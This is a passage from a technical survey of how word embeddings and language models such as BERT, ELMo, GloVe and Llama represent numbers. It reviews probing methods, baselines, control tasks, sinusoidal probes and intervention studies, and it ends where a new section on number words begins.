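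BERT's 0.52 on the hardest lists is also better than its decoding error would suggest. If each decoded value were off by an independent random amount, choosing the largest would give the right answer for fewer than 30% of these lists on either reading. The list probe must therefore be using information about order that the decoding probe misses. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. Comparing two decoded values became unreliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. A probe trained directly on the comparison generally did better, and much better in four of the seven open models.

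### Linear and nonlinear decoding

A linear probe succeeds only if size increases steadily along some direction in the vector space. A three-layer network can also follow curves and bends. Wallace and colleagues report decoding errors with both for the range 0–999:

| Vectors | Linear probe | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 275.41 | 292.88 |
| Word2vec | 29.04 | 18.77 |
| GloVe | 23.27 | 13.77 |
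| ELMo | 21.53 | 13.48 |
| BERT | 64.42 | 29.00 |

BERT benefits most from the more flexible probe, which cuts its error by more than half. But the linear probe's error of 64 is still far below the 289 from always guessing the middle of the range, so some direction in BERT's vectors roughly tracks size. This direction is enough for small numbers: on 0–50, the linear probe's error was 3.23 for BERT, about the same as for GloVe (3.21), though it was only 1.20 for ELMo.

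Fitting the right kind of curve can matter more than making a probe more flexible. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Earlier work had found that the embeddings of such tokens follow wave patterns. A wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same height at 71 and 81, so it can help identify the last digit but not the size. A slower wave gives the rough size. A linear probe fits a steady increase, so it cannot use the repeating waves.

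Their probe therefore starts from a fixed table S that describes each integer by sines and cosines of many frequencies:

f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x).

Here x is the embedding of a number token. The two matrices W_in and W_out are learned in training, and they map the embedding and the table's entries into a shared 100-dimensional space. The probe then outputs the integer whose entry best matches the embedding in that space. Because the table has an entry for every integer, the probe can output numbers that were not in its training data.

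The probe recovered the exact integer almost every time in nearly all the models, and did better than linear, logarithmic and binary-digit probes. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the result from embeddings to hidden states, using numbers in ordinary sentences and every layer of six models.

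The largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, was the exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern and the probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A probe can fail because it assumes the wrong pattern, even when the model handles the numbers well. Neither paper's result applies directly to BERT, which splits many numbers below 1,000 into pieces, but both suggest that BERT's vectors may contain more information about numbers than the linear probe, or even the nonlinear one, recovers.

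### Decimals and negative numbers

Wallace and colleagues also ran the list task on numbers with one decimal digit. In half the lists, all five numbers shared a whole part, as in 42.1, 42.7 and 42.4, so the answer depended only on the decimal digit.

| Vectors | Integers, 0–99 | Decimals, 0–99.9 | Integers, 0–999 | Decimals, 0–999.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
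| Character network, trained | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The paper singles out BERT as struggling with decimals and attributes this to its tokenizer. The results for the smaller range fit that account, but in the larger range ELMo loses 29 points and BERT only 11.

A probe that ignored the decimals would roughly match its integer score on half the lists and guess on the other half. For the smaller range, BERT would then score about 0.58, well below its actual 0.82, so its vectors do carry information about the decimal digit. For the larger range, ELMo would score 0.54 and BERT 0.41, not far below their actual scores, so the probes get little from the decimal digit once numbers have three digits before the point.

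Minus signs cause much less trouble. With integers from −50 to 50, BERT scored 0.94 and ELMo 0.96.

### Nearest neighbours in word vectors

One can also test vectors without training anything, by checking whether numbers close in value have similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

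Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, built three tests on this measure. For the number 3, with 4 as its neighbour, they work as follows:

- **One-vs-all:** the vector for 4 must be closer to that for 3 than the vector of any other number in the set.
- **Strict contrastive:** 4 must be closer to 3 than 5 is.
- **Broad contrastive:** 4 must be closer to 3 than the most distant number is, for example 1,000,000.

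They ran the tests with 2,260 numbers on older methods that give each word one fixed vector, so BERT was not included. They also predicted numbers' values from the values of their nearest neighbours in the vector space, with 20% of the numbers set aside for testing. The last column gives the R² of these predictions, the share of the variation in the true values that they account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

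| Vectors | One-vs-all | Strict contrastive | Broad contrastive | R² from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04% | 49.8% | 49.3% | – |
| GloVe, 6 billion words, 300 entries | 18.4% | 62.9% | 84.0% | 0.62 |
| GloVe, 840 billion words | 11.1% | 55.4% | 88.5% | 0.83 |
| FastText, Wikipedia | 13.9% | 60.0% | 96.2% | 0.71 |
| Skip-gram, window of 5 words | 8.9% | 55.4% | 96.4% | 0.76 |

Naik and colleagues conclude that the vectors hold only an approximate notion of magnitude. They suggest this notion comes from context, since small and large numbers appear next to different words. In Wikipedia and news text, "percent" and "January" tend to follow the numbers from 1 to 10, while "census" and "refugees" are among the words that follow much larger ones. These differences would separate 3 from 1,000,000 but not 4 from 5. When they retrained the vectors only on sentences containing numbers,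 the scores were about the same as with ordinary sentences.

The GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words do little better than guessing on the strict test, but they allow the best predictions of value. Wallace and colleagues got a decoding error of 13.77 for numbers up to 999 from GloVe vectors too. These results are compatible because cosine similarity takes account of everything in a vector, while a probe can pick out what it needs. Suppose each number had a vector with two entries, where the first is its value divided by 100 and the second reflects how people use it:

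- 71 → (0.71, 5)
- 72 → (0.72, 1)
- 12 → (0.12, 5)

The vector for 71 is far closer to the vector for 12 than to the vector for 72, so 71 fails the nearest-neighbour test. A linear probe that multiplies each vector's first entry by 100 and ignores the second still recovers all three values exactly.

A number's written form can act as the second entry does here. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* reports that newer language models' ratings of how similar two numbers are depend on both how close the values are and how alike the digit strings are. Prompted ratings are not distances between a model's vectors, but the same mixture in the vectors would lower the scores on all three tests.

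A vector that represents a number's size can still fail a strict test if it uses a different scale from the test. *Learning Numeral Embedding* (Jiang, Nian and colleagues, 2020) tests vectors for 2,342 numbers and includes a baseline whose vectors consist of the number's value on a roughly logarithmic scale, padded with constants. This baseline passed 84% of the one-vs-all tests, while ordinary skip-gram vectors passed 12%. Some of the baseline's failures probably come from its scale. Among 90, 100 and 111, the nearest number to 100 is 90 by subtraction but 111 by ratio, because 111/100 is slightly less than 100/90. The skip-gram vectors had much larger errors, with a number's true neighbour only the 144th closest on average.

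Some of the nearest-neighbour tests compare numerals with number words, for example by checking whether 3 is closer to "three" than to "four". Naik and colleagues found that most vectors did no better than chance on these. Only GloVe reliably placed 3 closer to "three" than to "billion", and one version of GloVe failed even that test.

### Distance, size and ratio effects in BERT and T5

People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Psychologists have known this since 1967. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for three such effects in the hidden states of six models, including BERT and the encoder of T5:

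- **The distance effect:** comparing x and y is easier when |x − y| is large, so 1 and 9 are easier than 1 and 2.
- **The size effect:** at equal distance, smaller numbers are easier, so 1 and 2 are easier than 8 and 9.
- **The ratio effect:** comparison gets easier as the larger number divided by the smaller one grows.

A frozen model has no reaction time, so the study assumed that two numbers are harder to compare when their vectors have a higher cosine similarity. It used only the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as words, because each is a single token in all six models. For every layer, similarity was fitted with a straight line for the distance and size effects, and with the curve a·e^(−bx) + c for the ratio effect. The table gives the R² of the fits, averaged over layers. The last column gives the correlation between the numbers' positions and a logarithmic number line.

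| Model | Distance | Size, words | Size, digits | Ratio | Logarithmic line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.960 | 0.803 | 0.851 | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| T5 encoder | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.886 | 0.826 | 0.475 |
| GPT-2 | 0.932 | 0.434 | 0.853 | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Average of six models | 0.950 | 0.596 | 0.842 | 0.789 | 0.560 |

The distance effect looks almost perfect, but the method tends to produce high scores. Shah and colleagues averaged the similarities at each distance before fitting a line to the eight resulting points. The point for distance 1 averages eight pairs, from 1 and 2 up to 8 and 9, so it can hide one badly placed number. They also rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1, so the fit does not show whether distance changes them a lot or hardly at all.

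The last column is a stricter check. It uses multidimensional scaling to place the nine numbers on a line so that the distances between them match the vectors as well as possible. In BERT's final layer, the positions correlated at −0.24 with the logarithmic line, although the R² for the distance effect was still 0.89. The digit 9 was furthest out of place in both BERT and T5, and Shah and colleagues suggest that its use in prices may be the reason. On average, BERT and T5 thus give similar vectors to numbers that are close in value, but these vectors do not reliably put 1 to 9 in order along a line.

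How a number's size shows up in the vectors also varies by layer. From BERT's first layer to its last, the fit for the distance effect fell from 0.98 to 0.89, while the fit for the size effect rose from 0.62 to 0.89. An experiment that uses only the last layer, as many do, can therefore reach a different conclusion from one that uses an early layer.

A model may be unable to use an orderly arrangement of numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found the same logarithmic arrangement in a Llama and a Mistral model. Llama compared magnitudes correctly 75% of the time when the larger was 1.05 times the smaller, and 89% of the time when it was three times the smaller. Mistral scored 50%, the same as guessing, on questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, because it chose its answer by position.

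### A number line in ALBERT's embeddings

Plotting the vectors can show structure that an average similarity hides. In *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) plotted the initial embeddings of ALBERT, a lighter relative of BERT that comes in four sizes, each in two versions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method isn't given the numbers' values, so if the numbers line up in order along the main direction, a probe can't have introduced that order.

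For the numbers from 0 to 20, digits and words formed two separate, elongated clusters. Values mostly increased along each cluster, in the same direction in both. The gap between the clusters can mislead a test of whether 7 is closer to "seven" than to other numbers, but a probe can learn to ignore the gap. The digits above ten lay closer together, as they would on a logarithmic scale. Zero and twenty were out of place.

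The numbers from 1 to 100 formed a horseshoe, with round numbers nearer the middle of the plot. This shape also complicates distance tests, because a straight line between a small number and a large one cuts across the gap and is shorter than the path along the curve. A nonlinear probe can follow the curve.

Wennberg and Henter also plotted "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" along the main direction alone. The words were in the right order in all eight models. For one model, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 60, because the direction can run either way and so two of the 120 possible orders count as correct. The gap between "hundred" and "thousand" was the smallest. This again fits a logarithmic scale, since that step is a factor of 10 and each of the others is a factor of 1,000. The ordinals from "first" to "seventh" were also in order, but "eighth", "ninth"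 and "tenth" were close together and often out of order.

These findings show that pretraining can put an approximate order of numbers into the embedding table itself. They come from looking at plots, without a score for how well value and position agree, and they cover only numbers that ALBERT stores as single tokens, not numbers that its tokenizer splits.

### Numbers inside sentence vectors

In practice, distances between vectors matter most in search. A text-embedding model turns a sentence into one vector, and a search system returns the sentences whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 such models on 1,000 financial questions, half asking for a value above a threshold and half for a value below one. Each question has two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one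 answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model succeeds if the question's vector is closer to the right answer's vector than to the wrong answer's.

When the numbers were rewritten in 17 other formats, the average accuracy over all models and formats was 54%, where guessing gets 50%. The table shows some of the results. The first two models are BERT-type models, and the other two build on much larger language models.

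| Model | Integers, 1–999 | One digit, as in 8 | Four digits, as in 3035 | As in 0.8 | As in 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE-BERT | 51.3% | 51.1% | 50.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| MPNet | 51.5% | 53.0% | 50.3% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 53.7% | 62.5% | 52.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 52.1% | 62.0% | 49.1% | 74.2% | 66.6% |
| Average of 13 models | 51.9% | 55.9% | 50.0% | 61.6% | 59.7% |

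With 1,000 questions, a score within about three points of 50% could easily be chance, so SimCSE-BERT shows no sign of comparing the numbers. The larger models do respond to the numbers, but mainly when they have only one significant digit. Writing numbers as words helped most models slightly, which suggests that splitting is only a small part of the problem. *NumColBERT* (2026) tries to fix the same weakness in search models by changing how they are trained, without altering the search process.

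The models were much more accurate on "above" questions than on "below" questions. The right answer to an "above" question always has the larger number, so the models must tend to pick the larger number whichever word the question uses. Their vectors therefore reflect the numbers, but the similarity between question and answer does not combine the number with the word "above" or "below".

The rest of the sentence also obscures the number. Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder, changing only the size of the holding from 1 to 1,000. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the similarity between versions with consecutive numbers was close to 1, and higher than the similarity between the bare numbers. Most models improved when they shortened the questions to the form "Which number is above 200?" and used bare numbers as answers.

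A probe can look past the shared wording, and Deng and colleagues trained a linear one to predict the number from the answer's vector. They report adjusted R², which corrects for the number of entries in the vector:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1),

where n is the number of test examples and p the number of entries. They conclude that numbers are easier to read from BERT-type models than from larger ones. But all 13 of their values are above 1, which is impossible when the formula applies. It breaks down if the vector has more entries than there are test examples. With 300 test answers (30% of 1,000) and 768 entries, n − p − 1 is −469, and the result then goes up as the predictions get worse.

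If n was 300, reversing the calculation gives an ordinary R² of about 0.80 for SimCSE-BERT and between 0.81 and 0.94 for most of the models whose vectors have 4,096 entries. MiniLM, which had the highest reported value, has an ordinary R² of about −0.13, worse than guessing the average. This undermines the conclusion that BERT-type vectors are easier to read.

It also suggests that SimCSE-BERT's sentence vectors contain a lot of information about the number, even though they score at chance on the similarity test. Some of that R² may come from the wording, because a sentence about a percentage stake usually contains a smaller number than one about a share price. An R² of 0.80 still leaves a typical error of about 45% of the numbers' standard deviation. If the numbers are spread evenly from 1 to 999, that error is too large to tell 180 from 220 reliably.

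## What a probe's score can prove

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the vectors, so it can mislead in two ways. The probe may learn the task from its own training examples, and its score may then be mistaken for evidence of what the language model encodes. Or the probe may be designed to detect the wrong kind of pattern and miss information that the vectors contain. Baselines and control tasks guard against the first error. The second is harder to avoid because nobody knows in advance what kind of pattern the probe should detect.

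### Random vectors and untrained networks

The simplest baseline is to give the probe random vectors. The random vector for 71 is no closer to those for 70 and 72 than to any other, so nothing the probe learns from its training numbers carries over to new ones. The list probe of Wallace and colleagues picked the largest of five numbers 16% of the time with random vectors, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. The probe's success with BERT's vectors therefore can't come from memorised training numbers, or from a flaw in the lists such as the largest number appearing too often in one position.

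An untrained network is a stricter baseline. Its weights are random, so its vectors contain only what the network's structure passes on from the input. On lists of numbers from 0 to 99, an untrained character-level convolutional network scored 0.97, above BERT's 0.95. Wallace and colleagues credit the convolutional structure, and note that random convolutional networks also extract useful features from images. An untrained LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the digits one at a time, scored only 0.70.

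The character network probably does so well because the probe has little left to learn. The string "71" already determines the value, since each digit is worth a fixed amount in each place.

A convolutional network with random weights scrambles the characters, but always in the same way, and its output still depends on which digit is in each place. The probe only has to learn each digit's value in each place. Every digit appears about eight times in each place across the 80 training numbers, and what the probe learns from them also holds for the other 20.

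A good probe score is not enough to show that a model understands numbers, because this network gets one without having learned anything. The score shows that a small model can work out the sizes of numbers from the vectors, which it can also do from the digits.

However, a fair baseline has to match the model. BERT reads tokens, and before training its embedding table holds an unrelated random vector for each one. An untrained BERT should therefore do about as badly as random vectors on numbers that have their own token, so BERT's score on those numbers reflects pretraining. This is less clear for numbers split into several tokens, because two of them can share a token even in an untrained model. ELMo reads characters, so much of its 0.98 score could come from its structure. Wallace and colleagues report no results for an untrained BERT or ELMo.

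Training the network makes more difference when the probe is tested on numbers outside the range it learned from. When Wallace and colleagues trained list probes on numbers from 0 to 150 and tested them on 151 to 200, the untrained character network fell to 0.41, while the trained one scored 0.73.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Instead of changing the vectors, one can keep them and change the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories:

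1. Draw a random label for every word in the vocabulary, keeping each label about as common as in the real task.
2. Give every occurrence of a word its random label, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.

Grammatical information in the vectors is no help with random labels. The probe has to recognise each word and remember its label, so its accuracy measures how well it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang define

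selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives the same definition. The table shows results for vectors from ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

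The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduces accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the usual way to constrain it but did not reliably help.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may score higher on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

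This control works because the same words occur in training and testing. The number tests use only numbers that the probe was not trained on. If each number were given a random value, the values of other numbers would give no information about the value of 71, so any probe would score at chance. Keeping the test numbers out of training, as Wallace and colleagues did, already rules out the memorising that a control task is meant to expose.

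For numerical answers, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes for geographical knowledge, shuffles the true values among the examples and compares errors:

error reduction = 1 − error on the real task / error on the shuffled task.

A probe scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than it would on shuffled values. Wallace and colleagues did not shuffle values, but their random vectors give a similar reference error. With that error as the denominator, the untrained character network scores 0.91, 0.97 and 0.98 for the three ranges, against 0.85 to 0.90 for BERT. This measure rules out memorised numbers, but only an untrained baseline can show whether the probe is learning the value of each digit for itself.

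*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the logic of control tasks. Its prompt-based probing method scored 74% on a random labelling of words, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although a different test had shown the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. If the vectors make each word easy to identify, they help with any labelling, even a random one, so low selectivity may be due to the vectors and not to an overpowered probe.

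A control also has to test for the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer when copied into another run. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model. For numbers, the equivalent control would shuffle values only among numbers with the same length and first digit. A probe that used only length and first digit would do as well on the shuffled values as on the real ones.

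### Four shapes of probe

A probe can also miss a pattern that is present. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) compared linear probes with two-layer networks that had 256 hidden units. The networks had no clear advantage, and the paper concluded that models store values linearly or nearly so. This conclusion assumes that a flexible probe would find any other pattern, but a general-purpose network may fail to learn a complicated pattern from a limited number of examples, even if it could represent it.

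Kadlčík and colleagues disputed the conclusion by building different patterns into their probes. They compared their sinusoidal probe with three others, where x is again the embedding of a number token:

- **Linear:** f(x) = aᵀx + b
- **Log-linear:** f(x) = exp(aᵀx + b) − 1
- **Binary:** f(x) = (W_out B)ᵀ(W_in x)

Here a and b are learned weights. The log-linear probe assumes that the logarithm of the value, not the value itself, rises steadily along one direction. Kadlčík and colleagues rounded the outputs of this probe and the linear probe to the nearest integer. The binary probe works like the sinusoidal one, but its fixed table B represents each integer with binary digits instead of sines and cosines, so 71 becomes 0001000111.

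The sinusoidal probe is no more flexible than a linear classifier, since it scores each of the 1,000 integers with a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Its advantage is that its table matches the waves in the embeddings.

Each model has just one embedding for 71, so a probe can't be trained on some examples of 71 and tested on others. Kadlčík and colleagues instead divided the 1,000 integers into 20 groups and held out each group in turn. During training, the sinusoidal and binary probes chose only among the training integers, but at test time they had to choose among all 1,000, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The sinusoidal probe's near-perfect scores come from this test.

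The probe scored zero on shuffled embeddings, so it cannot be getting its answers from the table of sines and cosines. That table already contains the order of the integers, and the shuffle leaves it unchanged while giving 71, for example, the embedding that belongs to 408. The probe also scored zero on random vectors, which are all that an untrained embedding table contains, so its near-perfect scores must come from pretraining. The evidence is weaker for the character networks, which get the digits as input.

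Kadlčík and colleagues present their result as contradicting the linear account, but the two studies used different measures. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* measured how far off the predictions were, while Kadlčík and colleagues counted only the exact integer as correct. A linear probe that typically misses by 20 tracks size well over a range of 1,000 but almost never predicts the exact integer. The same embeddings can encode a number's rough size along one direction and its last digits in several waves.

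*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) trained a separate circular probe for each digit, using 1,800 numbers with a Llama and a Mistral model, and then combined the predicted digits. It concluded that the models represent numbers digit by digit. This fits the sinusoidal account, because a wave that repeats every ten numbers represents the last digit.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* found that models represent magnitude on a smooth logarithmic scale. The study planned to test for periodic patterns only if its smooth curves explained less than 20% of the variation. They explained more than 68% in every case, so the study never ran the test. But the unexplained part, up to a third of the variation, is large enough to hold a periodic pattern. A poor fit can mean that a probe missed the only pattern present, but even a good fit doesn't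 rule out a second one.

### Whether the model uses the pattern

Even a perfect probe score shows only that the information is present in the model's vectors. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the model's answers change.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) did this with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on sums of numbers up to 260. It removed either the slow or the fast waves from the outputs of particular layers:

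| Removed | Correct sums | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | – |
| Slow waves, from the feed-forward layers | 35.9% | Off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit right |
| Fast waves, from the attention layers | 78.4% | Off by less than 6 |

The fine-tuned model therefore relies on slow waves for the rough size of the answer and on fast ones for the exact digit.

The same study tested what pretraining contributes. A small GPT-2 trained on the sums from random weights got 54% right. It got 100% right in all five runs when its token embeddings were copied from a pretrained model and kept frozen, with all other weights still starting out random. The pretrained embeddings contained something useful that the network had not learned from 27,400 training examples.

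Kadlčík and colleagues looked for a link between the numbers their probe misread and a model's arithmetic errors. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only four of the 1,000 integers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition test used numbers from 1 to 499, so only 4 could occur, and it appears in about 0.4% of the possible problems. Yet 4.6% of the model's addition errors involved a misread number, more than ten times the share expected if misreading and errors were unrelated. Subtraction shows no sign of a link, since misread numbers appear in about 0.6% of problems and 0.4% of errors. For some other models, the share of errors involving misread numbers is much higher, such as 41% for addition in OLMo 2 13B, but these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the problems contain a misread number.

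Kadlčík and colleagues then tried to repair the four embeddings. They froze the probe and adjusted each embedding until the probe decoded it correctly, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving the four numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. If the probe had picked up a pattern that the model does not use, fitting the embeddings to that pattern should not have helped. But the experiment covers only four numbers in one small model, and Kadlčík and colleagues call its scale anecdotal. They also report no comparison in which they moved the embeddings equally far in some other direction.

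The sinusoidal probe did poorly only on OLMo 2 32B, yet that model is as reliable at subtraction as at addition, with 0.37% of answers wrong. It must represent numbers in a way that none of the four probes captures. A probe's accuracy is therefore at best a lower limit on the information in the vectors.

### The same pattern across models and layers

In late 2025, a team that included Kadlčík extended the work from embeddings to hidden states in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They first compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. For every pair of models, the similarities among numbers matched more closely across the two models than the similarities among 1,000 random word pieces did. All eight models also shared the same 63 strongest wave frequencies, but the team chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off at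 which all the models agreed, so the perfect match is less striking than it sounds.

They also built a new probe. Kadlčík and colleagues' version mixes waves of fixed frequencies freely, so it doesn't strictly require a sinusoidal pattern. The new one assigns a single wave to each dimension and learns its frequency, height and starting point:

f(x) = Sᵀ(W_in x), with S = w_a sin(w_φ + w_f r).

Here r runs over the integers from 0 to 999, and w_f, w_a and w_φ hold the frequency, height and starting point for each dimension. The team tested the probe on numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal dates and word problems, again with unseen numbers. In most layers of six models, it recovered more than 90% of the numbers exactly. The weakest results were mainly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others too. Probes trained on artificial prompts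 like "x1 + x2 =" did not transfer well to ordinary sentences, while those trained on ordinary sentences worked on both. Results from tests that use bare numbers, as Wallace and colleagues' did, may therefore not carry over to ordinary sentences.

The study also shows how a probe of the wrong form can miss information. It tried to recover the earlier tokens of multi-token numbers from the hidden state of the last token. TunedLens, a general tool that translates hidden states into word predictions, recovered the second-to-last token only about half the time, and nothing more than two tokens back. The sinusoidal probe recovered the second-to-last token 99% of the time, although it too did much worse on numbers of more than three tokens. Someone who had used only TunedLens would have concluded that the model mostly forgets the start of a long number.

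To test whether models use the pattern in their hidden states, the team took multiplications and divisions that a model had got wrong and pushed the hidden state towards the pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The result shows that later layers respond to the pattern, but the method doesn't improve the model because it needs the right answer in advance. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that probes can also be more accurate than the model's own answers.

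The team lacked the hardware to include models with more than 30 billion parameters, so "universal" does not cover OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception.

### A visible wave that a linear probe cannot use

Researchers often look for periodic patterns without a probe. They put the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in order and use a Fourier transform to break the sequence into waves. If the embeddings tend to repeat every ten numbers, the result has a spike at period 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including GloVe. They even found them in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because round numbers are common.

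A count of occurrences plainly does not represent the last digit of a number. Fu and colleagues therefore asked when a spike at period T means that a linear probe can read a number's remainder after division by T. For T = 10 the remainder is the last digit, so 71 and 81 both belong to group 1. They proved a theorem with two halves:

- If the embeddings have no wave power at period T or its overtones, all groups have the same average embedding, and a linear probe can't tell them apart.
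- However much power there is, the groups can still overlap so badly that no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing.

The power measures only how far apart the group averages are. Whether a probe can separate the groups also depends on how widely the numbers within each group are spread, and in which directions.

The first half holds strictly only for probes that rely on the group averages. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 had the one-number embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 all had 0. Both groups would average 0, but a cut at −0.5 would still put five of the six numbers in the right group. The second half matters more in practice because trained embeddings always have some power at these periods.

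To prove the second half, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding with a single entry:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

This is the version for T = 10. With A = 5, two choices of B give:

| Number | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 5.21 | 222 |
| 72 | 10.21 | 227 |
| 81 | 5.24 | 253 |

When B is small, numbers with the same last digit lie close together, and a linear classifier can find the last digit by cutting the line in nine places. When B is large, numbers with different last digits alternate along the line. Nine cuts then leave ten stretches, each with a near-equal mix of digits, so the best possible accuracy is about 11%, compared with 10% for guessing. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

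The embedding with B = 31 is useless for predicting the last digit but very good for size. A linear probe for value would typically be off by less than 2 over the whole range from 0 to 999. With B = 0.03, the embedding is very good for predicting the last digit, but a linear probe for value would do hardly better than guessing the middle of the range. A failed probe for one numerical property is therefore weak evidence about whether the embedding encodes another.

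Fu and colleagues then trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

It is 0% at chance and 100% for a perfect probe. Gated DeltaNet is a newer type of recurrent network.

| Network | κ, remainder after division by 2 | κ, remainder after division by 10 |
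|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | About 0 | About 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its groups were far more spread out in some directions than in others, which obscured the differences between the groups. The LSTM was also trained with a different algorithm, but the Transformer still scored 72% for division by 10 when trained with that algorithm. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in Transformers, partly separated the LSTM's groups. The LSTM's poor separation was therefore due at least partly to how its layers connect.

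The experiments also bear on a question that Wallace and colleagues had left open, namely how training puts numerical information into the vectors. Fu and colleagues trained the same Transformer on altered versions of the text, or limited which numbers it could process together:

| Training condition | κ, remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85% |
| At most eight number tokens in view of one another | 77% |
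| No number token in view of another | 45% |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 29% |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

All five versions had nearly identical spikes. So the words around a number and the other numbers nearby both help the model learn last digits, while the frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes. When Fu and colleagues later fine-tuned two of these models on long additions, the one trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. But the second model had never seen a number in a meaningful context, so its embeddings may not be the only reason it learned more slowly.

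### What this means for BERT and T5

The language models in these studies are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. The models that Kadlčík and colleagues tested, and those that Fu and colleagues trained, have a single token for every integer up to 999. BERT and T5 split many of these integers into several tokens, and no one appears to have published a test for sinusoidal patterns or readable remainders on either model.

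Such a test would still be possible if some numbers had no single token of their own. GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the first 1,000 integers, yet Fu and colleagues' probe read the last digit of those almost perfectly (κ of 99.9%). They also tested numbers up to 999,999, using the last token's hidden state in a middle layer. The last digit is easy to read because the last token contains it. The last three digits are harder when the last token holds only one or two of them, but κ was still 98% for the smallest GPT-2, about the size of BERT-base.

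GPT-2's tokenizer also splits numbers irregularly, so irregular splitting alone does not stop a Transformer of this size from recombining the pieces. BERT trained on a different task and less text, and may not have learned to recombine them.

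## Number words: grammar, value and conversion to digits

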